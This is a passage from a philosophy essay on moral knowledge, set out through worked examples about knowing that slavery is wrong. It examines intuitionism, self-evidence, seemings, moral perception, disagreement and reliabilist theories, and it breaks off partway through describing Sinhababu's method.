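The American philosopher Robert Audi gave the definition of self-evidence that most recent intuitionists start from. As Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, reports it, a self-evident proposition is a truth that meets two conditions:

- (a) Adequately understanding it is enough to justify a person in believing it.
- (b) If she believes it on the basis of that understanding, she knows it.

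An adequate understanding of a proposition takes more than knowing roughly what its words mean. *The Seeming Account of Self-Evidence* quotes Audi's requirement that a person be able to apply the proposition to a wide range of cases, see some of what follows from it, and tell it apart from similar propositions.

Suppose it is self-evident that making someone another person's property is prima facie wrong. To understand this adequately, Rosa has to see that it applies to kind owners as well as cruel ones, and that it differs from the claim that nobody may work for another's profit. If her belief rests on that understanding, she knows it. Colin might understand the proposition just as well, but he believes it because a coin landed heads, so he does not meet condition (b). Una believes it because her parents told her. If she knows it, her knowledge comes from testimony, unless she has since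 come to believe it on the basis of her own understanding.

On Audi's definition, a person can understand a self-evident proposition and still doubt it. John Locke held that anyone who understands such a proposition will assent to it, whereas Audi claims only that she would be justified in doing so. One of Audi's examples is the proposition that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. Many people would deny this until they thought of a woman carrying a baby for her daughter. Someone might also understand one of Ross's principles and reject it because it conflicts with a theory she accepts.

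People can also disagree about which propositions are self-evident. Someone can know a self-evident truth without knowing that it is self-evident, so a philosopher could know several such truths while believing that there are none. The definition also allows a self-evident proposition to be proved later. Ross wrote that his principles cannot be proved and need no proof, but Bedke thinks he should have claimed only that they need no proof. If someone derived the duty to keep promises from a deeper principle, that duty could still have been self-evident all along.

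A proposition can be obvious without being self-evident. Sarah McGrath's example is that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Someone could fully understand this claim and still not be justified in believing it, presumably because they had never learned that smoking is harmful.

Only truths can be self-evident, so a planter who finds it evident that some people are born to serve is mistaken. But he cannot discover his mistake from the definition of self-evidence, and Väyrynen says he has not yet seen a reliable test for whether a proposition is self-evident.

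### Whether understanding can justify belief

Stratton-Lake followed Audi's account for some time but rejects it in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* (2016). He notes that "because I understand it" would be a very strange answer if someone were asked why they believe a moral principle. His argument depends on the distinction between analytic truths, such as "vixens are female", which are true in virtue of meaning, and synthetic truths, which are not.

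1. Whatever justifies a belief must have a suitable link to the truth of that belief.
2. If the belief is synthetic, the link must be evidence, meaning something that makes the belief more likely to be true.
3. Understanding a proposition is not evidence that it is true.
4. So understanding a synthetic proposition cannot justify anyone in believing it.

The argument does not apply to analytic truths, because someone who understands them has grasped what makes them true. But substantive moral principles do not seem to be analytic. "Murder is wrong" may be analytic if "murder" just means wrongful killing, but then it does not help us decide which killings are murder.

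The strange answer is not much of an objection by itself. If someone asked Rosa why owning people is wrong, she would not mention her understanding, but she might show it by describing what it is like to have one's children put up for sale. The third premise is harder to reject. A planter can apply the principle that some people may be owned, trace its implications and distinguish it from similar principles. He has all the abilities on Audi's list, yet the principle is false, so these abilities do not seem to make people more likely to believe true principles than false ones.

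Väyrynen raises a related difficulty. The philosopher Paul Boghossian counts a statement as analytic if grasping its meaning is enough to justify believing it, which is very close to Audi's notion of self-evidence. An intuitionist who wants self-evident principles to be synthetic therefore has to say what adequate understanding involves beyond a grasp of meaning. Intuitionists often reply with the example that nothing can be both red and green all over. People seem able to know this just by thinking about it, although nobody can derive it from definitions of the colours. The example may show that such knowledge is possible, but it doesn't explain how understanding provides it.

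More recently, Audi has suggested that adequate understanding puts people in direct contact with the concepts and relations that make a proposition true, and that this tends to produce an intuition. Schwind (2014), in *Moral Knowledge Without Justification?*, finds such accounts unconvincing. He explains how people make moral judgements by an unconscious system of rules, like the grammar that speakers follow without being able to state it, and treats the justification of those judgements as a separate question. An inborn moral grammar could explain why a principle seems true to people even if it is false.

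Stratton-Lake thinks that intuitions provide the justification, and by "intuition" he means a seeming, a state in which a proposition presents itself to the mind as true. Audi had mostly used the word for firm beliefs that are based on understanding and not inferred. But a belief cannot usually be evidence for itself, whereas the fact that something looks blue can be evidence that it is blue. A proposition can also still seem true to someone who has stopped believing it. Stratton-Lake has accepted a proof that 0.9 recurring equals 1, but it still seems to him that it doesn't. Similarly, cutting up the healthy man in Room 306 may still seem wrong to a utilitarian who thinks that the doctor should do it.

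One could then redefine a self-evident truth as one for which a clear intuition provides enough justification for knowledge. Stratton-Lake offers this definition and concludes that intuitionists might as well drop the term, because the intuition provides all the justification. He still gives understanding a role. Suppose a brain implant makes an obscure proposition seem true to someone who understands it no better than before. He thinks she has no more reason to believe it than she did before the implant. If so, whether a seeming justifies a belief depends partly on where the seeming comes from.

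### When slavery seems wrong

Michael Huemer defends a general principle about seemings, which he calls phenomenal conservatism. In Bedke's statement of it, if it seems to a person that something is so, and she believes it on the basis of that seeming, then her belief has some justification, which other considerations can outweigh or remove. The principle covers perception and memory as well as moral intuition. Applied to Rosa, it works like this:

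1. Rosa thinks about one person owning another, and it seems to her that this is wrong.
2. She believes that it is wrong because it seems so. She does not first form the belief that it seems wrong to her and then argue that things are usually as they seem.
3. Her belief therefore has some justification that does not come from another belief, and the regress stops.
4. If she has no good reason to doubt the seeming or to reject what she believes, she is justified.

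Una is justified in the same way, provided that slavery seems wrong to her and she believes it is wrong for that reason. The principle does not justify Colin's belief when he first forms it, because slavery did not seem wrong to him when he tossed the coin.

Suppose a planter thinks it perfectly proper to own people of African descent, because it seems so to him. On Huemer's principle, his belief starts out with the same kind of justification as Rosa's. Väyrynen notes that prejudice, emotion and some kinds of upbringing can make a false proposition seem true, and the planter would not notice any difference. Huemer can answer that the planter's justification is easily defeated, because the planter profits from slavery and the people he owns keep giving him reasons to think he is wrong. Bedke reports that Huemer distrusts intuitions that culture, self-interest or strong emotion may have shaped,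 and is more inclined to trust formal ones, such as the intuition that anything better than B must also be better than whatever B is better than.

But nobody had a greater interest in ending slavery than enslaved people. If self-interest alone discredited an intuition, their judgement that slavery was wrong would have counted for nothing, although they were the best placed to judge. To discredit the planter's intuition, one has to show that his interests distorted how things seemed to him, not just that he had them. A child growing up in his house may have no idea that anything has distorted her view. Huemer's principle, like evidentialism, implies that she is justified.

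Seemings that arise from earlier beliefs cause a different problem. Suppose Colin has been sure for twenty years that slavery is wrong and has forgotten about the coin. Believing this for so long has made slavery seem wrong to him whenever he thinks about it. If his belief now rests on that seeming, Huemer's principle gives it some justification, even though the seeming exists only because of the guess. Colin has done nothing to improve his position except forget how he formed the belief. The planter could gain some justification in the same way for a belief he first held only because it was convenient.

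A defender of the principle can accept this and say that Colin is now responding sensibly to how things seem, which is all that justification requires. Alternatively, she could require that a seeming come partly from understanding, as the implant case suggests, or from a reliable process, as externalists such as Peter Markie propose. Either requirement would deny Colin justification, but then Rosa's justification also depends on the source of her intuition, which she may not be able to discover by reflection. Cowan (2012), in *Intuition, Perception and Emotion*, concludes that intuitionists cannot appeal to the general principle and still have much to do to explain why moral seemings justify anything.

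Even if Huemer's principle is true, it is about justification, not knowledge. If a demon made everything seem other than it is, people would still be justified in trusting how things seemed, but they would know very little. A justified belief can also fall short of knowledge when it is true by luck. Slavery might come to seem wrong to the young man in the earlier example after he hears his teacher's verdict. His belief would then be true and supported by how things seem to him, but he would be right only because a false principle happened to condemn slavery.

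Stratton-Lake accepts that some intuitions justify belief without giving knowledge. His example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. He would not claim to know that diverting it is right, though he would claim to know that pleasure is better than agony. He says the intuition about the trolley is less clear, partly because the story leaves so much out. But clarity alone cannot distinguish knowledge from justified belief, since a false proposition can seem clearly true.

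Bedke describes a more promising view on which people sometimes apprehend moral facts. Two men may have indistinguishable experiences, and perhaps both are justified in believing that a dog is there, even though one sees a dog and the other hallucinates one. Likewise, Rosa and the planter both have moral seemings, but on this view only Rosa also apprehends the truth. This gives the right verdict, but the view needs an account of what apprehending a moral fact involves.

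### Moral truths built into concepts

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau offer one such account in *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014). They argue that some moral propositions are conceptual truths, which hold because of the nature of the concepts in them. One example is that it is wrong, other things being equal, to slaughter people for recreation. Someone who fully grasps the concepts of wrongness and recreational slaughter can then see that whatever counts as recreational slaughter also counts as wrong.

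This would partly answer Stratton-Lake, because a person who understood the proposition would grasp what makes it true. It would also connect a believer to moral truth without requiring wrongness to cause anything. If the claim that it is wrong to enslave people for profit is another truth of this kind, Rosa could know it by thinking carefully about what it means.

But it would follow that a planter who denies the claim does not fully grasp what wrongness is. Bedke objects that such views imply that too many people are conceptually incompetent. The planter has no trouble using the word "wrong" when a neighbour cheats him. His mistake about slavery is dreadful, but it does not seem to be a conceptual mistake like denying that vixens are female. Stratton-Lake makes a similar point about Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, who rejected some of the principles Ross accepted but do not seem to have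 misunderstood them.

A defender could reply that conceptual truths, like the one about the grandmother, are sometimes hard to see. This is fair, but people can correct a mistake about grandmothers with a moment's thought, while many planters defended slavery all their lives. If someone can have an ordinary command of moral concepts and still need much better moral judgement to see that slavery is wrong, then seeing it seems to depend mostly on judgement rather than on command of the concepts.

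### Seeing that something is wrong

People usually meet wrongdoing in particular cases before they think about principles. Audi, in *Intuition, inference, and rational disagreement in ethics*, notes that intuitionists do not regard judgements about particular acts as self-evident, and argues that people can be justified in making them without inference all the same. One way is by perception. Imagine a woman at a slave auction who watches a dealer sell a child away from her mother. A dog could watch the same sale. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, holds that the woman can also see that it is wrong, and his account of how she does so has roughly these steps:

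1. She sees and hears ordinary things, such as the dealer pulling the child away and the mother screaming.
2. These are among the features that make the act wrong.
3. Because she is morally sensitive, she has a felt sense that the act is wrong. This forms part of a single experience with what she sees and hears, and is not a separate reaction that follows it.
4. The experience can lead her straight to the belief that the sale is wrong, without any premise in between.

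On this account, wrongness itself does not have to cause anything, since the onlooker's experience is caused mostly by the ordinary features of the act. Audi compares moral perception to seeing that someone is angry. People see anger through its effects, such as a red face and shouting, and they see wrongness through its grounds. He thinks both can count as perception because what people see directly is reliably connected to what they see by means of it. Gilbert Harman argued that moral facts do not help to explain anyone's observations. A non-naturalist could use Audi's account to reply that the onlooker can perceive that the sale is wrong even if its wrongness plays no part in causing her experience.

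Williamson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a special kind of moral experience. He thinks people can recognise wrongness by sight. An expert can see that a chess position is a win for Black, and a boxer can see that his opponent is tiring, although neither fact is a matter of shape or colour. Likewise, a morally competent person can see that a kicking was wrong, and since seeing that something is so is a way of knowing it, she knows that it was wrong.

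Väyrynen worries that such knowledge may depend on background beliefs. He compares two friends who know about wine. Greg, a wine maker, checks for certain qualities and judges from them whether a wine is fine. Michael, a connoisseur, says he can simply taste that it is fine. It would be surprising if they knew this in two completely different ways, so perhaps Michael draws the same inferences as Greg but is less aware of them. If so, the woman at the auction may be inferring that the sale is wrong from what she sees and what she already believes about cruelty. Her knowledge would then rest partly on those earlier moral beliefs, and the regress would start again.

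Whether this follows depends on what her background beliefs do. Väyrynen, drawing on the philosopher James Pryor, distinguishes several roles they could play. They might affect what experience she has, supply concepts she needs, or be capable of defeating her justification. None of these roles makes her new belief inferential. Sunglasses, similarly, change what a person sees without justifying anything she believes about it. Her new belief depends on inference only if her background beliefs are part of what justifies it.

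Audi replies that earlier beliefs can influence moral perception but need not justify the beliefs it produces. He adds that someone may hold a belief without having inferred it, even if she has premises from which she could have. Väyrynen himself suggests that moral training might work like learning to read. Someone who knows English needed training to see at once what a sign says, but she does not use that training as a premise. He leaves open whether experience can represent an act as wrong in the way it represents a shape. Cowan is more doubtful and thinks that any justification from moral perception would probably be inferential or otherwise indirect.

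The comparison with reading seems good, and it would be enough to stop the regress. But the planter at the auction has also had moral training, and he sees nothing wrong with the sale he is watching. If the woman knows and he does not, it is because her training, unlike his, made her sensitive to what matters. Neither of them could find out whose training was better by looking harder at the auction.

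### Disagreement between thoughtful people

Intuitionists disagree even with one another. According to Ross, Moore thought people can grasp immediately, without proof, that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Ross made what he calls "a very genuine attempt" to give up his own conflicting view of promises, but could not. Both were careful philosophers who had thought about the question for years, yet at least one of them was wrong.

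Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses disagreement, among other things, to argue that intuitions are not enough. Put together from what Bedke and Väyrynen report, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who are equally thoughtful and well informed often disagree about morality, including about principles that some of them call self-evident.
2. At least one side in each disagreement is mistaken, and often there is no reason to think that one side is more likely to be right than the other.
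3. Self-interest, emotion, the way a question is put and the influence of powerful people can also distort moral beliefs.
4. So someone who knows all this should not rely on a moral intuition unless she has reason to think that it is one of the sound ones.
5. She can get such a reason only by inference from other beliefs, for instance about how she came to have the intuition.
6. So if her moral beliefs are justified, they are justified by inference.

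He compares an intuition to a thermometer picked at random from a box of a hundred, some of which are known to be unreliable. It would be foolish to trust the reading without checking it. The argument implies that slavery's seeming wrong to Rosa is not enough to justify her in condemning it, though she may still be justified. But if she has to check her intuition against other moral beliefs, they will need checking too, and it is not clear where she could stop.

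Some intuitionists answer that a truth can be self-evident even if not everyone accepts it. Ross thought people must reach a certain maturity to see such truths, and the eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke blamed some people's doubts on stupidity and corruption. On Audi's definition, a person can understand a self-evident truth without believing it. These replies show that disagreement is compatible with self-evidence, but they are a poor explanation of why Moore and Ross disagreed. Bedke points out that if understanding were enough to reveal these truths, one would expect moral philosophers to have converged on them.

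A more helpful reply is that people disagree less about basic principles than it appears. Two people may disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. Others agree about which considerations matter but disagree about how much weight each has, and Ross never claimed that the weights were self-evident. Kaspar, in *Rossian Intuitionism without Self-Evidence?* (2022), observes that people can change their minds about deeply held beliefs, such as whether to allow gay marriage, but not about whether it is right to keep promises or wrong to injure others. A planter and an abolitionist might well have agreed about promises and injuries between neighbours. They might also have disagreed about the factual question of what enslaved people were capable of. But if the planter thought that the suffering of enslaved people mattered less than his own,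 the two had a basic moral disagreement that this reply does not remove.

People who disagree about a moral question may still have the same intuitions. A utilitarian who would sacrifice one patient to save five may have as strong an intuition as anyone that this is wrong, but reject it because of her theory. In that case, she and her opponents disagree about how much weight to give the intuition.

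Audi and David Enoch suggest that someone's failure to share an intuition can be evidence that he is not an equally good judge of the matter. If a man could see nothing wrong with selling children, most people would rightly trust his moral judgement less. But the planter could dismiss abolitionists in the same way. To use this reply fairly, one needs a further reason to think that the other person has gone wrong, such as the planter's refusal to listen to the people he owns. Ross has no comparable reason to think that Moore has gone wrong.

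Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow challenge the last step of the argument. They treat the distorting influences as undercutting defeaters and point out that a person can defeat a defeater. If the factory visitor learns that red lights are shining on the widgets, but then finds out that someone has switched the lights off, she can go back to believing that the widgets are red because they look red. Learning that the lights are off removes an obstacle, but she still relies on her eyes. Similarly, Rosa might satisfy herself that she has nothing to gain from her view of slavery, that she formed it calmly, and that it doesn't depend on how anyone phrased the question. Her belief could then rest on her intuition, as it did before.

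This seems right, and it limits what Sinnott-Armstrong has shown. People who know about the distorting influences may have to do some checking, but the results need not become the basis of their moral beliefs. Väyrynen adds that the demand for confirmation is not specific to ethics. If people had to confirm their beliefs by inference whenever there was a significant chance of distortion, scepticism about much else might follow.

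Checking will not always confirm a principle that seems self-evident. Sidgwick proposed that such a principle should be clear and precise, survive careful reflection, be consistent with other principles that seem self-evident, and not be denied by experts. Ross's principle about promises would fail the last test, since Moore and Sidgwick himself were experts and denied it. Disagreement therefore seriously threatens confident claims about trolley cases, or about whether promises matter apart from their consequences. It is much less of a threat to the belief that slavery is wrong, which hardly any thoughtful person now rejects.

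However, Rosa would probably have thought differently if she had grown up in a society that accepted slavery. Williamson answers that people who know that the earth is round might have grown up in a society that was certain it was flat, with respected experts to explain why. Yet nobody concludes that these people do not know its shape. A critic may say that the belief in a round earth rests on real expertise, while the flat-earthers' experts only appear to have it. Williamson replies that a moral realist can say the same about slavery, because the society that accepts it is morally less advanced. The comparison shows that the mere possibility of a different upbringing does not rule out knowledge. But it is harder to explain how anyone found out that slavery is wrong than how astronomers and navigators found out the shape of the earth.

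## Reliability: moral beliefs from processes that mostly yield truths

Astronomers and navigators found out the shape of the earth by methods that usually give the right answer. Reliabilists think any belief's standing depends on whether the person formed it in a way that tends to lead to the truth, even if she cannot show that it does. In a work published in 1931, Frank Ramsey wrote that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. The simplest modern version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* sets out, drops the requirement of certainty. On this version, a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and a reliable process formed her belief.

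Alvin Goldman developed a reliabilist theory of justification in 1979. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, he observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, and that people regard such beliefs as unjustified. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, and people regard those as justified. The truth ratio of a process is the number of true beliefs it produces divided by the number of beliefs it produces altogether, so a process that yields 90 true beliefs out of 100 has a truth ratio of 0.9. Goldman's theory has two main principles:

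1. If a process does not start from other beliefs, the beliefs it produces are justified if its truth ratio is high.
2. If a process does start from other beliefs, as inference does, it must be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually leads from true beliefs to true beliefs. The beliefs it starts from must also be justified.

Goldman did not say exactly how high the ratio must be, because the ordinary idea of justification is vague, but it must be well above 0.5. A justified belief can therefore be false.

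Colin's belief that slavery is wrong is unjustified on this theory, because a coin gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question only about half the time. Arthur's reasoning is valid, so it is conditionally reliable. But it starts from the belief that whatever the law forbids is wrong, and it is hard to think of a reliable process that would have given him that belief. Una got her belief from her parents, and Sanford Goldberg argues that the justification of a belief based on testimony depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed it. If he is right, two Unas with the same memories and experiences can differ in justification because their parents formed their opinions differently.

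The theory also deals well with Colin twenty years later, when he has forgotten the coin. Unlike Huemer's principle about seemings, it implies that his belief is unjustified, because the belief still comes from a guess, and neither memory nor habit can make an unjustified belief justified.

### Knowing what one cannot defend

People can often recognise things without being able to explain how. David Copp's example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a dollar bill, which most people can recognise even though few understand the economic and political conditions that make it one. Copp thinks it would be preposterous to deny that they are justified in believing they have a dollar bill in front of them. He argues that some people, at least, have a similar sensitivity to morality. They notice what matters in a situation, such as the pain of a burning cat, reliably draw the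 right conclusion, and are reliably motivated to act on it.

The last of these seems unnecessary for knowledge, since a man too depressed to care what happens to the cat might still know that burning it is wrong. But Copp's main point is persuasive. A farmhand who has watched an overseer flog someone may know that it was wrong even if a clever planter could out-argue him. According to reliabilism, he needs a reliable way of telling right from wrong, but he doesn't need to be able to answer the planter's arguments.

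In *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), Russ Shafer-Landau treats some general moral principles as self-evident but gives a broadly reliabilist account of how people know that a particular act is wrong (see Kawall's 2005 review). According to Lillehammer's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shafer-Landau thinks it is self-evident that, other things being equal, it is wrong to taunt and threaten the vulnerable, or to sell someone's secrets purely for personal gain. He thinks no verdict on a particular act is self-evident, not even that it would be wrong to blow up the earth tomorrow. But on his account people can know such verdicts without inferring them if they reach them by generally reliable methods, which include applying self-evident principles.

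Ross denied that anyone could know these verdicts, because there is no rule for weighing one duty against another. Shafer-Landau can reply that people who are good at weighing duties do not need a rule. He compares moral judgement to the expertise of mechanics and Latin teachers. A good mechanic may be able to tell what is wrong with an engine from its sound, although he could not write down a rule for doing so.

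On this account, Rosa can know that a particular act is wrong without knowing that she knows it or that her methods are reliable. Lillehammer objects to Shafer-Landau's claim that moral facts, and the reliable methods for discovering them, might be unknowable. He finds this as implausible as the idea that table manners could be correct without anyone being able to detect it. But this is mainly an objection to Shafer-Landau's moral realism. Someone who thinks, as Copp does, that moral truths depend on human needs could also accept that people know many of them without being able to say how.

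### Which process produced the belief

Reliabilism needs a way to decide which process to assess, a difficulty known as the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman give the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near his house. His belief comes from perception, more specifically from vision, and more specifically still from visually recognizing a maple tree in sunlight. These processes may produce true beliefs at different rates, and choosing one seems arbitrary.

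The problem is worse for moral beliefs, because people's moral judgements seem to be much more reliable on some subjects than on others. Suppose Rosa was appalled by a memoir by a woman who had escaped slavery, and so came to believe that slavery is wrong. One could describe the process that led to her belief as moral intuition, a response to harm, or something narrower. The table covers 1,000 moral beliefs that people in Rosa's town have formed by intuition. Its numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that a process must have a truth ratio of at least 0.8 to justify a belief.

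| Description of the process | Beliefs | True beliefs | Truth ratio | Is Rosa justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral intuition | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | No |
| Response to harm | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Response to harm to strangers | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | No |
| Response to harm to strangers, after hearing their own account | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | Yes |

Moral intuition as a whole does badly in this town partly because 300 of the beliefs come from disgust at other people's food, dress and sexual habits, and only 100 of those are true. Rosa felt no such disgust, so it seems unfair to count those beliefs against her. But if narrower descriptions are always better, one could describe the process as "reading this memoir and concluding that slavery is wrong", which has a truth ratio of 1 simply because slavery is wrong. Every true belief would then count as justified, including Colin's.

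Jack Lyons suggests using psychology to choose the description. He identifies a process by the procedure the mind follows and the conditions that affect that procedure in a regular way. Lighting affects how people recognise trees, so it belongs in the description of Smith's process, but the colour of Smith's socks does not. Similarly, if people judge harm to strangers differently once they have heard the strangers' account, the bottom row of the table describes Rosa's process best. The description should mention slavery only if people's minds work differently when they think about it. This seems to be the right kind of answer, although psychologists would have to discover which conditions matter.

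Erik Olsson proposes classifying a belief-forming process by the description ordinary people would give of it. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and the viewers largely agreed on which verbs described how the characters had done so. People might agree less about Rosa. An abolitionist would say she had listened to someone who knew what slavery was like, while a planter would say a sentimental book had carried her away.

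Other reliabilists reply that everyone has this problem. Juan Comesaña points out that evidentialists also have to say what a person based her belief on, and he thinks they will face much the same difficulty. Goldman adds that one can often tell that a process is reliable without being able to describe it exactly. In his example, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots, and can reasonably conclude that her technique is reliable even if he cannot say what it is. This is true, but Henry can see the ball go through the hoop, whereas nobody can see in the same way whether Rosa's moral judgements are true.

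### Reasonable people who are badly misled

In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) describes Renée, whose life seems ordinary, although a demon causes all her perceptual experiences. When she seems to pick up her coffee cup, there is no cup. Her senses are completely unreliable, but most people think she is justified in believing that she is holding a cup. If so, a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable process.

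An ordinary upbringing can mislead someone about morality, without any demon. Evidentialists say that the planter's daughter, who trusts her parents and teachers, is justified in believing that slavery is permissible. A reliabilist might agree, reasoning that children who trust their parents and teachers mostly form true beliefs. But if we describe the process more narrowly, as trusting slaveholders about slavery, it is very unreliable.

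Some of the standard replies to the demon case do not help with hers:

- Comesaña distinguishes between being reliable in the believer's world and being reliable in the actual world. Perception is reliable in the actual world, so in one sense Renée is justified. But slaveholding towns were part of the actual world.
- Other reliabilists ask whether a process is reliable in normal conditions. Demons are not normal, but slavery was common for much of history. If "normal" means "favourable to forming true beliefs", one has to know which moral beliefs are true before one can say which conditions are normal.
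- Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs and call a belief justified if it comes from a process on the good list. This explains why they call Renée justified. But a planter's good list might include believing ministers and leave out believing slaves, so it is a better theory of what people call justified than of what is justified.

Some reliabilists deny that Renée's beliefs are justified but say that she is blameless for holding them. Beddor illustrates the idea with a driver whose speedometer has just broken. It reads 59 miles per hour when he is doing 61, and the limit is 60, so he breaks the limit but has a good excuse. The idea fits the planter's daughter rather well. A reliabilist can say that she has done nothing wrong in trusting her parents, without saying that her belief is justified.

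The objection is less serious for reliabilism about knowledge. Neither Renée nor the planter's daughter has knowledge, since what they believe is false. Even if the demon had by chance put a real cup where Renée seemed to see one, she would not know it was there. To that extent, the cases support the view that knowledge, at least, requires a reliable connection to the truth.

### Accurate hunches

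BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, raises the opposite difficulty, since his belief comes from a reliable process but seems unjustified. In a moral version of the case, a man called Silas wakes up after a blow to the head and finds that whenever he hears of a dispute, however complicated, a verdict about who acted wrongly comes into his mind. His verdicts are always right, but he has never checked any of them and has no idea what they depend on. One day he hears of a quarrel over an inheritance, barely follows it, and becomes convinced that the elder sister acted wrongly. Simple process reliabilism implies that he knows this, but he seems to have no more right to his opinion than Colin has to his.

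A reliabilist could say that other people withhold the word "justified" because a sudden hunch resembles processes they already distrust. This may explain their reaction, but it does not show whether they are correct. Lyons gives a more substantial reply. He thinks a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and inborn constraints. A power that comes from a blow to the head does not qualify, but an ordinary moral sense might. Plantinga's requirement that faculties work properly would exclude Silas for a similar reason. But if Silas had grown up with the same blank hunches, he would probably still seem unjustified to many people, so the origin of the hunches cannot be the whole problem.

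Comesaña adds a requirement that the person base her belief on evidence. On his view, a belief that does not rest on other beliefs is justified if and only if she bases it on some evidence she has, and forming that belief on that evidence is a reliable process. Silas has no evidence about the sister, because he barely followed the story. The farmhand saw the flogging and heard the victim cry out, and his belief responds to what he saw and heard. This is the best of the replies for moral beliefs, because it excludes Silas without requiring the farmhand to produce an argument. It requires an account of what counts as having evidence, because the farmhand might fail too if only evidence that a person can put into words counted.

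### Getting it right through ability

Process reliabilism, at least in its simple form, does not exclude luck. The young man trusted a usually sound teacher who condemned slavery on a false principle. This was a reliable process, since advisers with good records are mostly right, but his belief was true only by luck. Adler uses a variant of a lottery case to argue against analysing justification or knowledge in terms of a high truth ratio. In an ordinary lottery with a million tickets and one winner, someone who believes before the draw that his ticket will lose uses a method with a truth ratio of 0.999999, yet many people would deny that he knows it will lose. Raising the required ratio therefore does not seem to solve the problem.

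Virtue reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa and John Greco require a closer connection between the process and its success. For Sosa, a competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries, and an epistemic competence is a disposition to reach the truth. He holds that a person knows something if and only if her belief is correct because she exercised such a competence. In a parallel case, Geraldine throws a basketball well, but one person knocks it off course and another then knocks it into the hoop. She has shown skill and scored, but she has not scored because of her skill.

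Sosa applies this to a man who believes that someone in his office owns a Ford. A colleague called Nogot has given him misleading evidence that he owns one, while another colleague, Havit, really does. The man's competence explains why he holds the belief but not why it is correct. The same distinction can be used for moral beliefs:

- Rosa is right about slavery because she is good at recognising what makes the treatment of people wrong.
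- The young man chose his adviser sensibly, which explains why he believes that slavery is wrong. But the teacher gave the right answer because of a false principle, not because of good moral judgement.
- Ben, who accepted Rosa's verdict on the farm that trapped its workers in debt, also chose his adviser sensibly. But in his case the adviser's competence explains why the answer was right.

Ben's case shows that the relevant competence may belong partly to someone else. If Sosa insisted that Ben's own ability explain his success, Ben would seem to have little claim to knowledge, as would most people who learn things from others. If the speaker's ability also counts, Sosa's view explains the difference between Ben and the young man, which evidentialism could not. It also sensibly implies that Una knows slavery is wrong if her parents, or whoever taught them, had good enough judgement to find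 that out.

Virtue reliabilism also fits the way people talk about moral judgement, as something that some people have more of than others and can improve with experience. But a person can have good judgement about some things and not others. Karen Jones's Peter, who is bad at spotting sexism, might be an excellent judge of whether someone has broken a promise. Process reliabilists say this creates a dilemma for virtue reliabilists. If a competence is a general ability to judge right and wrong, having it does not settle whether a particular belief is knowledge. If it is an ability to use a particular process, the generality problem returns, because virtue reliabilists have to say how broad the ability is.

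The view may also fail to exclude some cases of luck. In a well-known example, a driver looks at the only real barn in an area full of convincing fakes and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight seems to explain why he is right, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. Duncan Pritchard responds by also requiring that the belief could not easily have been false.

### Checking moral judgement

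We can find the truth ratio of a thermometer's readings by comparing them with those of a better thermometer, but to find the truth ratio of Rosa's moral judgements, it seems we must already know which of them are true. In *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, Shafer-Landau (2012) says that independent confirmation of a faculty requires warranted beliefs from another faculty. For example, beliefs that result from brainwashing may still be plausible if evidence untouched by the brainwashing supports them. It is hard to see what independent evidence could support moral judgement as a whole.

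It can be much easier to show that a moral belief comes from a bad source than to show that it comes from a good one. People know that tinted glasses distort colours because they know what colours things are, but recognising a bad source doesn't always require knowing the truth. Shafer-Landau imagines a man who says that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the oceans, having taken the number from the US trade deficit. People can see that this method is worthless without knowing how many fish there are. Similarly, one can sometimes discredit a moral belief without knowing the moral truth, as with Colin's coin.

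Perception seems to be in a similar position. A man who doubts his eyes can look again, touch the object, or ask somebody else, but each of these checks also relies on his senses. Beddor argues that the man can still be justified in believing that his senses are reliable if that belief comes from a reliable process, such as remembering how often they have been right. This reasoning will not convince a sceptic, but reliabilists do not think that justification requires it to.

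This reply can make confirmation too easy. Jonathan Vogel imagines Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge without any reason to think it works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable. Rosa could do the same with her conscience, and so could a planter. Each could consider a hundred cases, note every time that an act seems wrong and that it is wrong, and end up with a perfect score.

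Some philosophers think Roxanne's procedure is faulty because it could never have produced evidence against the gauge. Most checks on perception can reveal errors. A man who thinks he sees a step, for example, may put his foot out and find nothing there. Moral judgements can also fail some checks, as when someone condemns an act, hears the other side, and changes her mind. But her new opinion is another moral judgement, and she has nothing comparable to the missing step to show that it is better than the old one. The comparison with perception therefore shows that some circularity is unavoidable, but checks on perception are considerably stronger.

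None of this prevents Rosa from knowing that slavery is wrong. If reliabilism is true, she needs to be reliable but doesn't have to prove that she is. But a philosopher who wants to decide whether Rosa knows more than the planter cannot just assume that she is the reliable one.

### From non-moral evidence to moral conclusions

Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, argues that one can measure the reliability of moral beliefs without assuming which of them are true. His method has three stages:

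1. Divide the processes that produce beliefs into types whose truth ratios are predictable. Instances of a process should have the same causal structure, just as samples of gold have the same atomic structure and therefore the same melting point. Like Lyons, he distinguishes processes by how they work and by conditions such as brightness and distance, and not by what the beliefs are about.
2. Measure the truth ratio of each process without using moral premises.
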